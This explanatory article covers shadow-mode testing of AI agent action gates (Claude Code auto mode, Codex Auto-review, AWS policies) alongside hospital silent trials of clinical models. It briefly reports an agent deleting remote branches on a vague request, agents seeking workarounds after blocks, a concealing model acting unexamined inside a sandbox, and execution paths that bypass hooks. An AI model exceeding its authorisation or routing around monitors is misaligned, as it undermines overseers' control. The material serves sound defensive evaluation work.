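# Testing an AI agent's action gate in shadow mode before letting it block

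## What an action gate does and what shadow mode can measure

An action gate is a monitor that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the action runs, and can allow it, block it or pass it to a person. In shadow mode, the gate checks the agent's live work and logs its verdicts, but every proposed action goes ahead regardless. Teams use shadow mode to learn how often the gate would interrupt legitimate work, and what it would catch, before they switch it to enforcement, where it can block actions.

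### Where the gate sits

An agent of this kind is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model cannot open a file or reach a network by itself, so it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool (such as a shell, file editor or web browser) and supplies the arguments, such as the command to run. The program, called the harness, executes the call and adds the output to the conversation, which the model reads before writing its next call. A coding agent fixing a failing test may repeat this loop dozens of times as it reads files, edits one, runs the tests and finally pushes the change to a shared repository.

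A gate sits between an agent's tool call and its execution. Prempti, an experimental open-source gate from the Falco security project, is about the simplest example. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), to which Falco belongs, a hook fires before each tool call and an interceptor sends the call to a rule engine, which returns allow, deny or ask. "Allow" lets the call run, "deny" stops it and sends the agent a message giving the reason, and "ask" escalates the call by prompting the user to decide. A denial need not end the task, because the agent can read the reason and try something else.

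Until recently, the usual gate on a coding agent was its user, who had to approve most commands by hand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and interprets this as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. Two widely used coding agents now use a second model to make the decision, in quite different ways.

### Claude Code's auto mode

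Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent, on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). It is now the default mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a fixed sequence of decision steps, in which the first matching step determines the outcome.

Claude Code checks permission rules first. Users and administrators can write rules that allow, deny or force a prompt for particular tools or commands, and most actions that match a rule never reach the classifier. Many users have written rules so broad (any shell command, any Python script) that even the most dangerous commands would bypass the classifier. Claude Code therefore suspends those broad rules while auto mode is on and keeps the narrow ones, such as permission to run `npm test`.

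Claude Code approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory without consulting the classifier, except for a few protected paths and the first read outside the working directories. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* argues that a user can review such edits later through version control, and that routine coding should not have to wait for the classifier.

Nearly everything else goes to the classifier: shell commands, web fetches, calls to external tools, and file operations outside the project. The classifier is a separate language model (by default Claude Sonnet 5) that works in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass it and run. When it flags an action, the second stage takes the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. The first stage can be overcautious because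 the slower second stage clears most of its false alarms, though the second stage also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first had caught.

At launch, Anthropic's classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code strips out the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and it strips out tool outputs because attackers can plant instructions in web pages and files. Removing this text makes the classifier somewhat less accurate. For example, if the user never named job "abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic has since added context, including the project's standing instructions (a file named CLAUDE.md) and, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, the current state of the repository.

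The gate's verdict depends on what the user authorised as much as on how dangerous the action is. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a delete command. Auto mode would block that because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. Some of the classifier's documented rules block an action whatever the user requests, while others allow it if the user names the exact action. For example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push (overwriting the shared history), but "force-push this branch" does. The same command can therefore be harmful in one session and benign in another, so nobody can label it correctly from the command alone.

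When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and may try a different approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a set of limits on which files and network addresses its commands can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that whatever the sandbox permits runs without review. The agent must request approval for anything else, such as editing a file outside the writable folders or making a network request that the sandbox blocks. Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of a person.

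The reviewer gets the exact request and a compact transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs. The transcript excludes the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. So it has evidence that auto mode's classifier lacks, but it is also more exposed to anything an attacker has planted in a file.

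An approved action runs. After a denial, Codex passes the rationale to the main agent and tells it not to seek the same outcome by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Codex aborts the turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews of that turn. The user can approve a denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer still checks it.

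In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue for using a separate agent as the reviewer because the main agent is optimised to finish the task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. In their illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7.

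A gate's coverage is the share of an agent's actions that it examines, here 7.2%. Low coverage isn't a defect in itself, because the sandbox limits what the other actions can do. But the reviewer's record contains no information about those 9,280 actions, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intent could take actions within the sandbox that Auto-review never examines. Claude Code's coverage has a different gap: a narrow allow rule can let through a destructive argument that the rule's author did not foresee. One setting closes this gap by sending almost every shell command to the classifier, which delays each one.

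A gate can also examine an action without knowing what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes `make clean && make`, a standard way to delete old build files and recompile. A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes. It might remove the build folder in one workspace and the source code and its entire history in another, but a gate that reads only the command gets the same input in both cases. Auto mode's classifier can judge a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the text is in the transcript, but it may not be able to judge a script that was already in the repository.

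### Shadow mode, replay, benchmark, enforcement

*Faramesh* (2026), a design for an authorisation layer between agents and their tools, defines shadow mode as authorisation "evaluated and recorded without enforcement". Amazon's cloud division, AWS, documents a working version in its AgentCore service, which puts a gateway between agents and tools and checks each request against a list of policies. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, each policy is either ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. The service evaluates both kinds on every request, but only the ACTIVE policies determine the decision.

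AWS counts both the requests that a trial policy matched and the requests on which it would have changed the decision had it been active. These counts can differ because a new policy may match a request that an existing one already denies, which adds no new interruption. AWS treats a sustained zero in the count of changed decisions as the key signal that promoting the policy will not block current traffic, but a policy that never fires may simply be broken. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent system's written output, not its actions. At one point during development, the monitor's enforcing mode was connected incorrectly and silently did nothing. When a later 12-day window produced no verdicts, Wu reported the monitor's live precision as undefined and did not treat the lack of verdicts as success.

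Other products have the same switch under other names. Prempti has a Monitor mode, which the CNCF recommends as the starting point. Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense* advises customers to run its detector in Detect mode and review what it flags in real traffic before moving to Enforce.

Replay differs from shadow mode in that it runs the gate over the logs of finished sessions. It takes few resources, and a team can repeat it on the same actions with every new version of the gate. Sometimes it is the only option. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) mentions third-party agent services that expose their logs but offer no way to intercept a call. Whether replay reproduces the live verdicts depends on the gate's inputs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a checker whose verdict is a deterministic function of its inputs, so its verdicts on finished traces and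 live calls are identical. Gates built on language models seldom have this property. Claude Code, for instance, runs `git status` just before certain destructive commands and shows the classifier the result. If the log did not keep that result, a replay has to run without it. Replay also does not measure the delay that the gate adds to live work, or how often its check fails to return a verdict.

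Trębacz and colleagues estimated how much friction Auto-review would cause by replaying internal Codex sessions from March 2026 and measuring how often the reviewer accepted requests that users had approved. To measure safety, they used partly synthetic test sets, because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

Such a test set is a benchmark, and whoever constructs its cases knows the right answer to each. Wu and colleagues built one with 102 dangerous tasks in which the harm is hidden inside a tool that the agent has to run. They gave each task a safe twin with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool, so any block on a twin is a false positive. Benchmarks supply harmful actions in useful numbers, which live work rarely does. But they cannot supply the mix of actions in a particular team's work, and the next calculation shows how much that mix matters.

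### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Scoring a gate requires a judgement, made independently of the gate, of whether each action should have been blocked under the written policy. This judgement is the action's reference label. An action counts as harmful if it should have been blocked and as benign otherwise. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions during a shadow run. The gate examines 2,000 of them (20% coverage), and reviewers label all 2,000.

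| Gate's verdict | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would block | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Would allow | 4 | 1,956 | 1,960 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign actions that the gate would block (24 of 1,980, or 1.2%). The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful actions that it would let through (4 of 20, or 20%), and recall is the share of harmful actions that it would block (16 of 20, or 80%). Precision is the share of harmful actions among those the gate would block (16 of 40, or 40%). Prevalence is the share of actions that are harmful (20 of the 2,000 examined, or 1%).

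The 98.6% overall agreement between gate and labels is useless as evidence that the gate works, because a gate that allowed everything would agree with the labels 99% of the time. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) reports a similar problem in practice, with a checker that ran only in shadow mode and judged whether agents' tasks could count as complete. The checker reached 98.58% agreement on the 1,548 samples with a comparable outcome, but only 2 of the 518 samples it marked as blocked or risky were real cases. Its developers did not give it the power to block.

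Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the gate. With recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and prevalence $p$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

The example gate has a precision of about 98.5% on a benchmark where half the cases are harmful. The same gate's precision is 40% when 1% of cases are harmful and about 6% when 0.1% are, so at the lower rate about fifteen of every sixteen blocks would hit legitimate work. A team can therefore learn very little from a benchmark's precision figure about what its own users would experience.

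Because the gate doesn't examine every action, each of these measures can be calculated over the examined actions or over all actions. If five of the 8,000 unexamined actions were also harmful, the gate would miss 9 of the 25 harmful actions across all the agent's work, giving an FNR of 36% instead of 20%. The FPR would fall to 0.24% because the denominator would include thousands of benign actions that the gate never examined. Both pairs of figures are correct, but either is nearly meaningless in a report that doesn't name the set of actions. People writing a report may also be tempted to combine the low FPR for all actions with the low FNR for examined actions.

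### What the shadow log leaves out

A shadow run records the gate's verdicts on real work, with the team's own repositories, habits and unusual internal tools. It can expose faults that no test author thought of. For example, Wu found a systematic false positive in the monitor's first production run in shadow mode. The run does not produce reference labels, so people or some other independent process have to produce them afterwards.

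The log also cannot record what an agent does after a block, because shadow mode blocks nothing. If an agent proposes a force push at step 12 of a session and the gate's verdict is "block", the push still happens, and step 13 builds on it. Under enforcement, the agent would have received a denial at step 12 and done something else, perhaps asking the user or trying a different command to the same end. Every later verdict in that session therefore applies to an action taken after a push that enforcement would have prevented. In OpenAI's snapshot, four of the seven denied actions led to a safer alternative and three to a question for the user, which could be observed only because the gate was actually blocking actions.

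Harmful actions go ahead in shadow mode unless another safeguard stops them. If the gate correctly flags the deletion of a production database, it logs the flag but doesn't prevent the deletion. The team's existing protections, whether a sandbox, approval prompts or older rules, therefore need to stay on during the trial, which then measures what the gate would add to them.

AgentCore has two switches named LOG_ONLY, one for a single policy and one for the whole policy engine, and they are easy to confuse. The policy-level switch leaves every other active policy enforcing. AWS notes that when the engine-level switch is on, no policy can deny anything, including the active ones, so a team that uses it to test one new rule also stops enforcing all its old ones.

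## What hospitals learned from silent trials

Hospitals use silent trials, their version of shadow mode, to test machine-learning models that predict disease or read scans. The model runs on current patients, but the people treating them don't see its output. Several research teams have published figures for the same model on stored records and then on live patients. The live figures are usually worse, and in one case the main cause was an image file format.

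### How a silent trial works

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe three stages that their Toronto hospital follows. Developers build a model and test it on past records, then run it in a silent trial. The model then enters a clinical evaluation, in which staff see its output and can act on it.

During the silent stage, clinicians assess and treat patients as usual. The model receives live data, and researchers store its predictions and compare them with what later happens to the patients.

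Hiding the output protects patients from an unproven model and prevents the model from biasing its own evaluation. In Kwong and colleagues' trial, a kidney counted as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery to clear it. A surgeon who had seen a high predicted risk might have been more willing to operate, and the model would then have helped cause the outcome used to score it.

Past records cannot replace a silent trial because patients, equipment and medical practice change after developers collect the data, and live data can arrive late or with gaps. A silent trial also lets a hospital estimate how many alerts its staff would receive, as Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*. Among hospital groups that introduced models to predict when patients would deteriorate, silent evaluations lasted from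 half a month to ten months, averaging 4.4 months, according to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*.

### The kidney model that flagged every case

The model in the Toronto trial reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by urine draining poorly. Some cases resolve without treatment, while others need surgery. Infants may go through years of repeat scans, and sometimes painful tests, before doctors know whether they need surgery. Kwong and colleagues wanted a model that could use the images to identify which cases do.

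Their main measure was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A model of this kind gives each case a score, and its users choose a threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate (FPR), and the curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

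$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-).$$

A value of 1 means that the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The original dataset held 1,643 kidney observations from 294 patients. On a random fifth of it, the model reached an AUROC of 0.90. The silent trial ran from August to December 2020 and collected 523 observations from 150 new patients. The AUROC on these was 0.50. The model flagged every kidney at the threshold the team had set to aim for 90% recall. The confidence interval around the 0.50 had no width, which suggests that the model gave every image practically the same score.

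Kwong and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the model's poor performance. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different even after identical processing. The differences in age and side were statistically significant and medically plausible as causes, so the team built a version of the model that accounted for both, but its AUROC was 0.51, barely better than chance.

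The image format mattered far more. The original dataset consisted of JPEG files and the new one of PNG files. Running the PNG files through the same processing steps did not help. When the team also saved the processed images as JPEGs and read them back in, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both datasets, and it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial with 711 observations from 202 patients.

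| Test data | Model and images | AUROC | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth of the original data | Original | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
| Silent trial 1 | Original | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Silent trial 1 | Images saved as JPEG, age and side added | 0.85 | 98% | 68% |
| Silent trial 2 | Same, retrained on both earlier datasets | 0.91 | 97% | 46% |

The team found the file-format problem by experimenting on data from the first silent trial, so the score of 0.85 on that same data shows little more than that the repair worked there. The 0.91 comes from data the team didn't use for the repair, so it is a better estimate of how the model would do on new patients.

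Users could not tell even from the AUROC of 0.91 what share of the model's flags would be wrong, because AUROC does not depend on prevalence or on the threshold in use. Only 75 of the 711 observations in the second trial were of obstructed kidneys. With 97% recall and an FPR of 46%, about four in five flags would have fallen on kidneys that did not need surgery. That many false alarms may be acceptable when a missed obstruction can lead to a child losing a kidney, and Kwong and colleagues chose the threshold because they considered missed cases particularly harmful.

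### Smaller falls in other hospitals

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) reports a decline that was harder to notice than a collapse to 0.50. DEPLOYR is software for running researchers' models inside a hospital's electronic record system, and the team tested it at Stanford by silently deploying twelve models. Each model predicts whether one component of a blood test, such as sodium or haemoglobin, will come back abnormal. The models are eventually meant to reduce wasteful testing, since a test whose result is easy to predict may not be worth ordering.

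Between 11 January and 15 February 2023, the models ran whenever a clinician signed an order for the relevant test, but the clinician didn't see their output. All twelve models had a lower AUROC than on past records, by about 0.05 on average. The sodium model's AUROC fell the most, from 0.79 to 0.71, while the calcium model's fell only from 0.80 to 0.79. For several of the models the confidence intervals overlap, so chance could account for any one of those drops. Chance is much less likely to explain why all twelve fell, even allowing for many of the models being tested on the same patients.

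Corbin and colleagues offer three possible reasons, without estimating how much each contributed. First, patients and clinical practice may have changed since the training data was collected, between 2015 and 2021. Second, the team trained the models on a research warehouse, which holds copies of the hospital's records that have been converted several times, but the live models drew on the record system itself, and the translation between the two was imperfect. Third, some data that appeared in the warehouse to have been available when the clinician placed the order could not be retrieved at that moment. The models did better on orders for which more data was available, which fits the third explanation.

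A silent run can also reveal a mistake in how researchers chose their test cases. For example, they may have excluded patients based on information that wasn't available when the prediction was due. Tests on data from the warehouse don't reveal this mistake because the stored records already include what happened later. Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final decision to deploy on the silent-trial figures where possible. Cloud computing for the whole silent run cost under $300, excluding staff.

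A more recent trial used technology closer to that of action gates. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of language-model steps that reads the notes of cancer patients on immunotherapy. The system looks for six side effects, including lung and heart inflammation, and records the severity of each, whether the clinician blamed the drug, and how certain the clinician was. It runs the detection and grading steps three times each, and another model settles disagreements.

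The team measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. On 263 past notes, the system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects. It then ran silently on 884 new notes from May to July 2025, and scored 0.72 on current events and 0.79 on past ones. These scores are not quite comparable, because the 0.92 covers detection alone while the silent-trial scores also cover the questions of blame and certainty. But the system had scored above 0.9 on those questions too in the earlier test, so most of the drop is probably real. Gallifant and colleagues attribute it to a wider range of cases, new note templates and differences in how clinicians write. They had tuned the system's instructions on only 26 notes, all from patients with one of the six side effects.

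People had to read and label all 884 notes to produce these scores. An oncologist and a research assistant both labelled the first 102 and agreed closely. The assistant labelled the remaining 782 alone.

### What the reviews found, and what CANAIRI proposes

These three trials are unusually informative. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., Nature Health, 2026) found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 described a silent trial. The 75 varied widely in their names for the method, their descriptions of it and their reasons for using it. They overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as AUROC, precision and recall. Far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against what was true of the patients in the clinic, and those checks varied in thoroughness. Few reported much about the people who would use the model or how it would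 fit into their work.

In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov said more bluntly that some trials used measures with no clinical value and others did the bare minimum. No formal guidelines for silent trials existed then, though individual teams had published their own protocols. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022), for example, gives one for models that run in real time in intensive care.

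A second review, by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found that strong results on past data often did not last in later tests. Its eighteen studies include the Toronto trial, so it is only partly independent evidence. Performance did not fall in every study, however. Schinkel and colleagues monitored a model in real time while withholding its outputs from clinicians, and its performance held steady as conditions in the hospital changed.

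Several of the people who wrote the Nature Health review belong to CANAIRI (the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials), an international group led by Melissa McCradden that is developing consensus standards for silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025) that hospitals use silent trials too rarely and for too few purposes. A trial can help a hospital choose the threshold for a flag, test whether the model fits the daily workflow, check data security and see whether the model works equally well for different groups of local patients. Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* proposes the name "translational trial" for this broader exercise, which would also cover legal, ethical, economic and environmental questions. McCradden would like silent trials to be mandatory before a hospital adopts an AI tool.

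Some of this is already practice. Kwong and colleagues timed their software, which took under a minute per prediction, and compared results by sex, ultrasound machine and postal code. They also gave families a questionnaire, and 68% of the 44 who answered supported using AI in their care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British National Health Service shadow run whose results were used in the system's configuration settings and safety case. The rest of CANAIRI's list is a proposal, and there is little evidence yet on whether the broader trials catch more failures than the narrow ones.

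### What carries over to an action gate

The most useful lesson for a team testing a gate is that bad inputs can make it fail even when its judgement is sound. The Toronto model had learned real information about kidneys, but it became useless when the files changed. A gate could fail in the same way if, for example, the live harness shortened long commands or left out the project's standing instructions. Shadow mode would show this, provided that the gate receives exactly what it would receive under enforcement.

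Replay has its own version of the Stanford problem with unavailable data. The log of a finished session contains the output of every command and often the user's reaction to it. A gate that reads the whole log while judging step 12 has evidence that did not exist when the agent proposed that step, so its score will be too good. To avoid this, a team has to cut off the log at the moment of each decision.

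In both fields, repairs need to be tested on fresh data. Teams will adjust a gate after reading its first shadow log, and it will naturally do better on that log. Kwong and colleagues were in the same position with their 0.85. Only new actions, collected after the change, can show whether the improvement extends beyond the first log.

The gate's verdicts also need to stay hidden from the people who produce the reference labels. Gallifant and colleagues ran a separate randomised study in which 17 research staff labelled notes with and without the system's suggestions. On one set of notes, agreement between staff on severity rose from 0.22 without the suggestions to 0.85 with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team thinks staff probably anchored on the suggestions. People who can see the gate's verdicts while labelling an agent's actions could easily do the same, which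 would make the gate look more accurate than it is.

Other parts of the hospital experience transfer less well. Hospitals often get the right answer eventually, when the laboratory reports the sodium level or the child has surgery. Even then the answer can be imperfect, since the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon and the family. Most of an agent's actions have no comparable result to check against, and a deleted branch may go unnoticed for months. People have to label the actions, so the 884 hand-read notes are a better guide to the workload than the blood tests.

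Harmful actions by a coding agent are also likely to be much rarer than positive cases in hospitals. In the Stanford trial, between 8% and 47% of the live orders had abnormal results, depending on the test. A shadow run as large as the second Toronto trial might not contain a single harmful action. It could still give a fair estimate of the false-positive rate, but it would give almost no information about the false-negative rate.

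The biggest difference from the hospital trials is that an agent can react to the gate's decision, whereas an obstructed kidney does not react to a diagnosis. An agent may well try another route after a block, and the shadow log cannot show this because shadow mode blocks nothing.

Hospitals do face a version of this problem once staff can see the predictions. If an alert leads to treatment and the treatment works, the patient stays well, and the alert looks like a false alarm in the data. Corbin and colleagues also note that if clinicians followed their models' advice and cancelled the most predictable tests, the results needed to check those predictions would never exist. They suggest withholding the output in a random share of cases, so that some results remain unaffected. Poursoltan and colleagues conclude that silent deployment cannot establish whether a system improves outcomes once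 people act on it, and that this generally takes a study designed to measure cause and effect. Liang (2025) describes one such study, a randomised pilot across 9,270 hospital admissions of an alert against repeat blood tests.

In a hospital, though, a clinician usually decides whether to act on a prediction, and can ignore a bad one. When a gate is enforcing, its blocks take effect immediately, and the agent may respond within seconds, many times in a session. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* discusses AI agents in pathology laboratories, which can also take actions of their own. It recommends a pilot between silent mode and full deployment, in which the agent has limited privileges, a person explicitly approves its actions, and staff have already tested a way to work without the agent.

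## Setting up the shadow run and its records

A shadow run is useful only if the gate runs under the same conditions as when it will block actions, and if the records show which actions it evaluated. Most of the preparation has to happen before the gate returns its first verdict.

### Policy, pass criteria and versions

The team starts by writing the blocking policy, which states which actions the gate should block and which of those it should allow if the user has asked for them by name. Reviewers will later use this policy to label actions. If the team writes it after seeing what the gate flags, the policy is likely to drift towards what the gate already does.

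The team next sets the pass criteria: the highest acceptable false positive rate (FPR), the lowest acceptable recall on a set of known harmful actions, the longest acceptable delay, and the largest acceptable share of actions left without a verdict. It helps to choose measures that the team can keep tracking once the gate starts blocking actions. OpenAI tracks escalation, approval and rejection rates, added latency, user overrides and the most frequently flagged commands, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

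Rules for excluding data belong in the same document, because a team that has seen the results can usually find a reason to drop a day with unwelcome results. Wu set such rules before reading the data from the output monitor's shadow trial. The rules covered a day at the boundary of the trial window and a day when the host machine was shut down.

Wu's trial also shows the value of a short preliminary run before the registered one. The false positive on the first day came from a rule against repeated boilerplate, which fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately shared. Wu corrected the rule that day and re-ran the offline tests before the registered 26-day window opened. The monitor flagged nothing during that window, which is decent evidence that the fix held but doesn't show what the monitor would catch.

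Once the counted run begins, the gate, the policy and the agent should not change. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes an agent defence system that does not let anyone edit a policy in place while a shadow run is using it. Freezing the agent is harder because vendors update their products often. If an update can't wait, the team should analyse the data from before and after it separately.

Hosted gates need particular care. Anthropic lets users choose the exact model behind Claude Code's classifier, but this setting only covers requests that Claude Code sends itself. In many sessions, the server now does the review unless the user turns this off.

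### Placing the gate

During the shadow run, the gate should sit exactly where it will later block, because its position determines what it can examine. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight places or arrangements for a control. The accompanying software runs a fixed set of actions and compares the control's log with a record from the operating system's kernel, which observes nearly everything a program does. The software then classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something other than the policy.

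A gateway in front of the agent checks only the tool calls that pass through it. A hook inside the harness checks the calls that the harness dispatches, but it can miss jobs the agent hands to a scheduler and anything a background process does after the call that started it returns. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that five of the 15 paths bypass every arrangement except a control in the kernel. However, a kernel control's records contain no message content and include activity from unrelated programs. The test workload exercised only four of the paths, so they derived the rest of the analysis from the designs rather than from measurements.

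The gate's position among other hooks also affects which actions it receives. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, the documentation for its Azure operations agent, explains that hooks run in sequence and that the first one to deny or ask ends the chain. A shadow gate at the end of the chain therefore never receives the actions that earlier hooks stopped. This is fine if the gate will stay in that position once it can block actions. If the team plans to remove an earlier hook, the shadow run will underestimate how many actions the gate will have to check.

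Existing safeguards should stay on during the run, but a shadow gate can accidentally switch them off. In Microsoft's system, a hook can return "no objection", which leaves the decision to the other checks, or an explicit "allow", which skips the tool access policies and the usual approval step. A shadow gate that returned "allow" for everything would therefore remove protections, so it has to abstain. In Claude Code, a hook abstains by exiting successfully and printing nothing, according to Anthropic's hooks reference.

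The gate also needs the same inputs and time limit it will have once it can block actions. Holding each action until the verdict arrives or the limit expires is more realistic than running the gate in the background, though it makes users wait. In a background run, the agent's command may finish before the gate checks it, so a check for uncommitted files could happen after they are already gone. Claude Code also exempts background command hooks from its normal timeout, so a background run would give little idea of how often the gate would be too slow.

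The team should confirm that the gate is running before counting anything. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the software company logged every tool call by Cursor, a coding agent, on its developers' machines. The deployment tool showed success on every machine, but no data arrived because Cursor reads its hook settings only at startup and nobody had restarted it. Elastic also found that a script failed to run, without any error, when its path contained a space. One way to catch such failures is to have the agent propose a harmless action that the policy must flag, on every type of machine, and to repeat this test throughout the run.

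### Choosing the period

AWS recommends a representative window of "days or weeks" of real traffic. The right length depends mostly on how often the team does the deployments, migrations and emergency repairs that a gate is most likely to flag. Two weeks without a release or an outage will contain few of them. If they happen monthly, the run should last at least a month.

The mix of tasks is easy to misjudge. At Elastic, file reads outnumbered shell commands by roughly four to one. Nearly a fifth of all events came from Cursor's command-line version, which the company would not have guessed from the number of installations. A shadow run limited to the desktop editor would have missed all the events from the command-line version, which also runs in automated jobs with no user present.

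If there are too many actions to check them all, the team can run the gate on a sample, as *Persona Guardrail* does. When people will label the results, sampling whole sessions is safer than sampling single actions, because labelers often need to see the earlier steps to understand an action.

### What each record must hold

Each proposed action gets one record, including those on which the gate did not run.

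| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Action | Tool, full arguments, working directory, time |
| Context | The exact input the gate received, with the results of any checks it ran |
| Verdict | Score and threshold, decision, rule that matched |
| Run status | Fired, ran without firing, or did not run, with the cause |
| Delay | Time from proposal to verdict |
| Session | Session and call identifiers, step number, desktop or command line |
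| Versions | Gate, its model, policy, agent, harness |
| Aftermath | Whether the action ran, what other safeguards did, later reversals or complaints |

Context is the part of the record teams are most likely to skimp on. When a gate's verdict depends on what the user authorised, as in auto mode, the people labelling the action need the same messages and instructions the gate received. The record must also include the results of any checks the gate ran, because the files may have changed by the time people label the action.

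Scores are worth keeping for allowed actions as well as flagged ones, because a team that wants to lower the threshold needs to know how many more actions the gate would flag. If the gate gives only a yes or no, as the first stage of auto mode's classifier does, the record can hold each stage's answer instead of a score.

The record should list the versions used to judge the action, which may differ from those on the settings page. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that reports the saved and enforced revisions of a policy separately, because a change takes time to reach every server.

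Elastic's first log format held only the user's identity and the raw message from the hook. All the information was there, but it was nested three levels deep and in a different place for each type of event, which made it hard to query. Elastic then copied the tool name, command, file path and similar fields to the top level. It also kept the raw message, so the logs captured new fields in Cursor's updates from the first day.

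The outcome of a call is known only after the gate has given its verdict, so the two records must share a call identifier. The records should keep the same format once enforcement begins. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for checking the actions of company agents, recommends this so that a team can follow its policy's behaviour from observation to blocking.

### Why a pass and a skipped check need different records

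Many logs record only whether a check fired. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) measured what such a log can leave out. The agent in this study turns written requests into interactive artifacts that run in a browser. A vision model judges each build and may trigger another attempt. Automated validators examine the build separately. Static validators read the source code, while runtime validators load the build in a browser and probe it. Xu asked which of 13 validators were good enough to become hard gates.

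The validators check finished builds rather than proposed actions, but a team faces the same decision at the end of a shadow run. Xu counted a build as broken if the vision model failed it or a user reported that it did not work, and as acceptable if it passed, was published and drew no complaint. Xu evaluated the runtime checks on 550 builds, 235 of them broken, and the static checks on 350, half of them broken. Each check's score was the share of broken builds it flagged minus the share of acceptable builds it flagged, which is recall minus FPR. A check that fires at random scores about zero.

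| Check | Fired on broken builds | Fired on acceptable builds | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| script-error | 63 of 235 | 15 of 315 | +22.0 |
| engine-metadata | 57 of 175 | 28 of 175 | +16.6 |
| version-pinning | 29 of 175 | 15 of 175 | +8.0 |
| editable-schema | 174 of 175 | 175 of 175 | −0.6 |
| interaction-smoke | 50 of 235 | 73 of 315 | −1.9 |
| blank-frame A | 0 of 235 | 0 of 315 | 0.0 |

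If all 13 checks were useless and independent, there would be about a 49% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance test. Xu therefore applied a Holm correction, which demands stronger evidence when there are many tests. Only script-error and engine-metadata remained significant after it. Two others, including version-pinning, looked promising before the correction or on one test but not another. A team that tries a dozen gate rules at once has the same problem and should allow for it in its pass criteria.

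Even script-error caught only about one broken build in four. If 10% of builds were broken, its false alarms (4.3% of all builds) would outnumber its correct ones (2.7%).

The other nine checks did not detectably separate the two groups. Three fired on at least 96% of both, three fired on similar minorities of each, and three never fired. Of those last three, one examined the document's language setting and two were meant to detect blank screens. Xu also tested a blank-screen detector on 239 screenshots that people had labelled, 90 of them blank, and it fired on none. It reports a blank only when the points in a sparse grid are all almost the same colour. Adjusting the threshold would not have fixed it, because average brightness, the kind of measure it approximates, separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.59. In the log, every blank build looked the same as one that a working detector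 had cleared.

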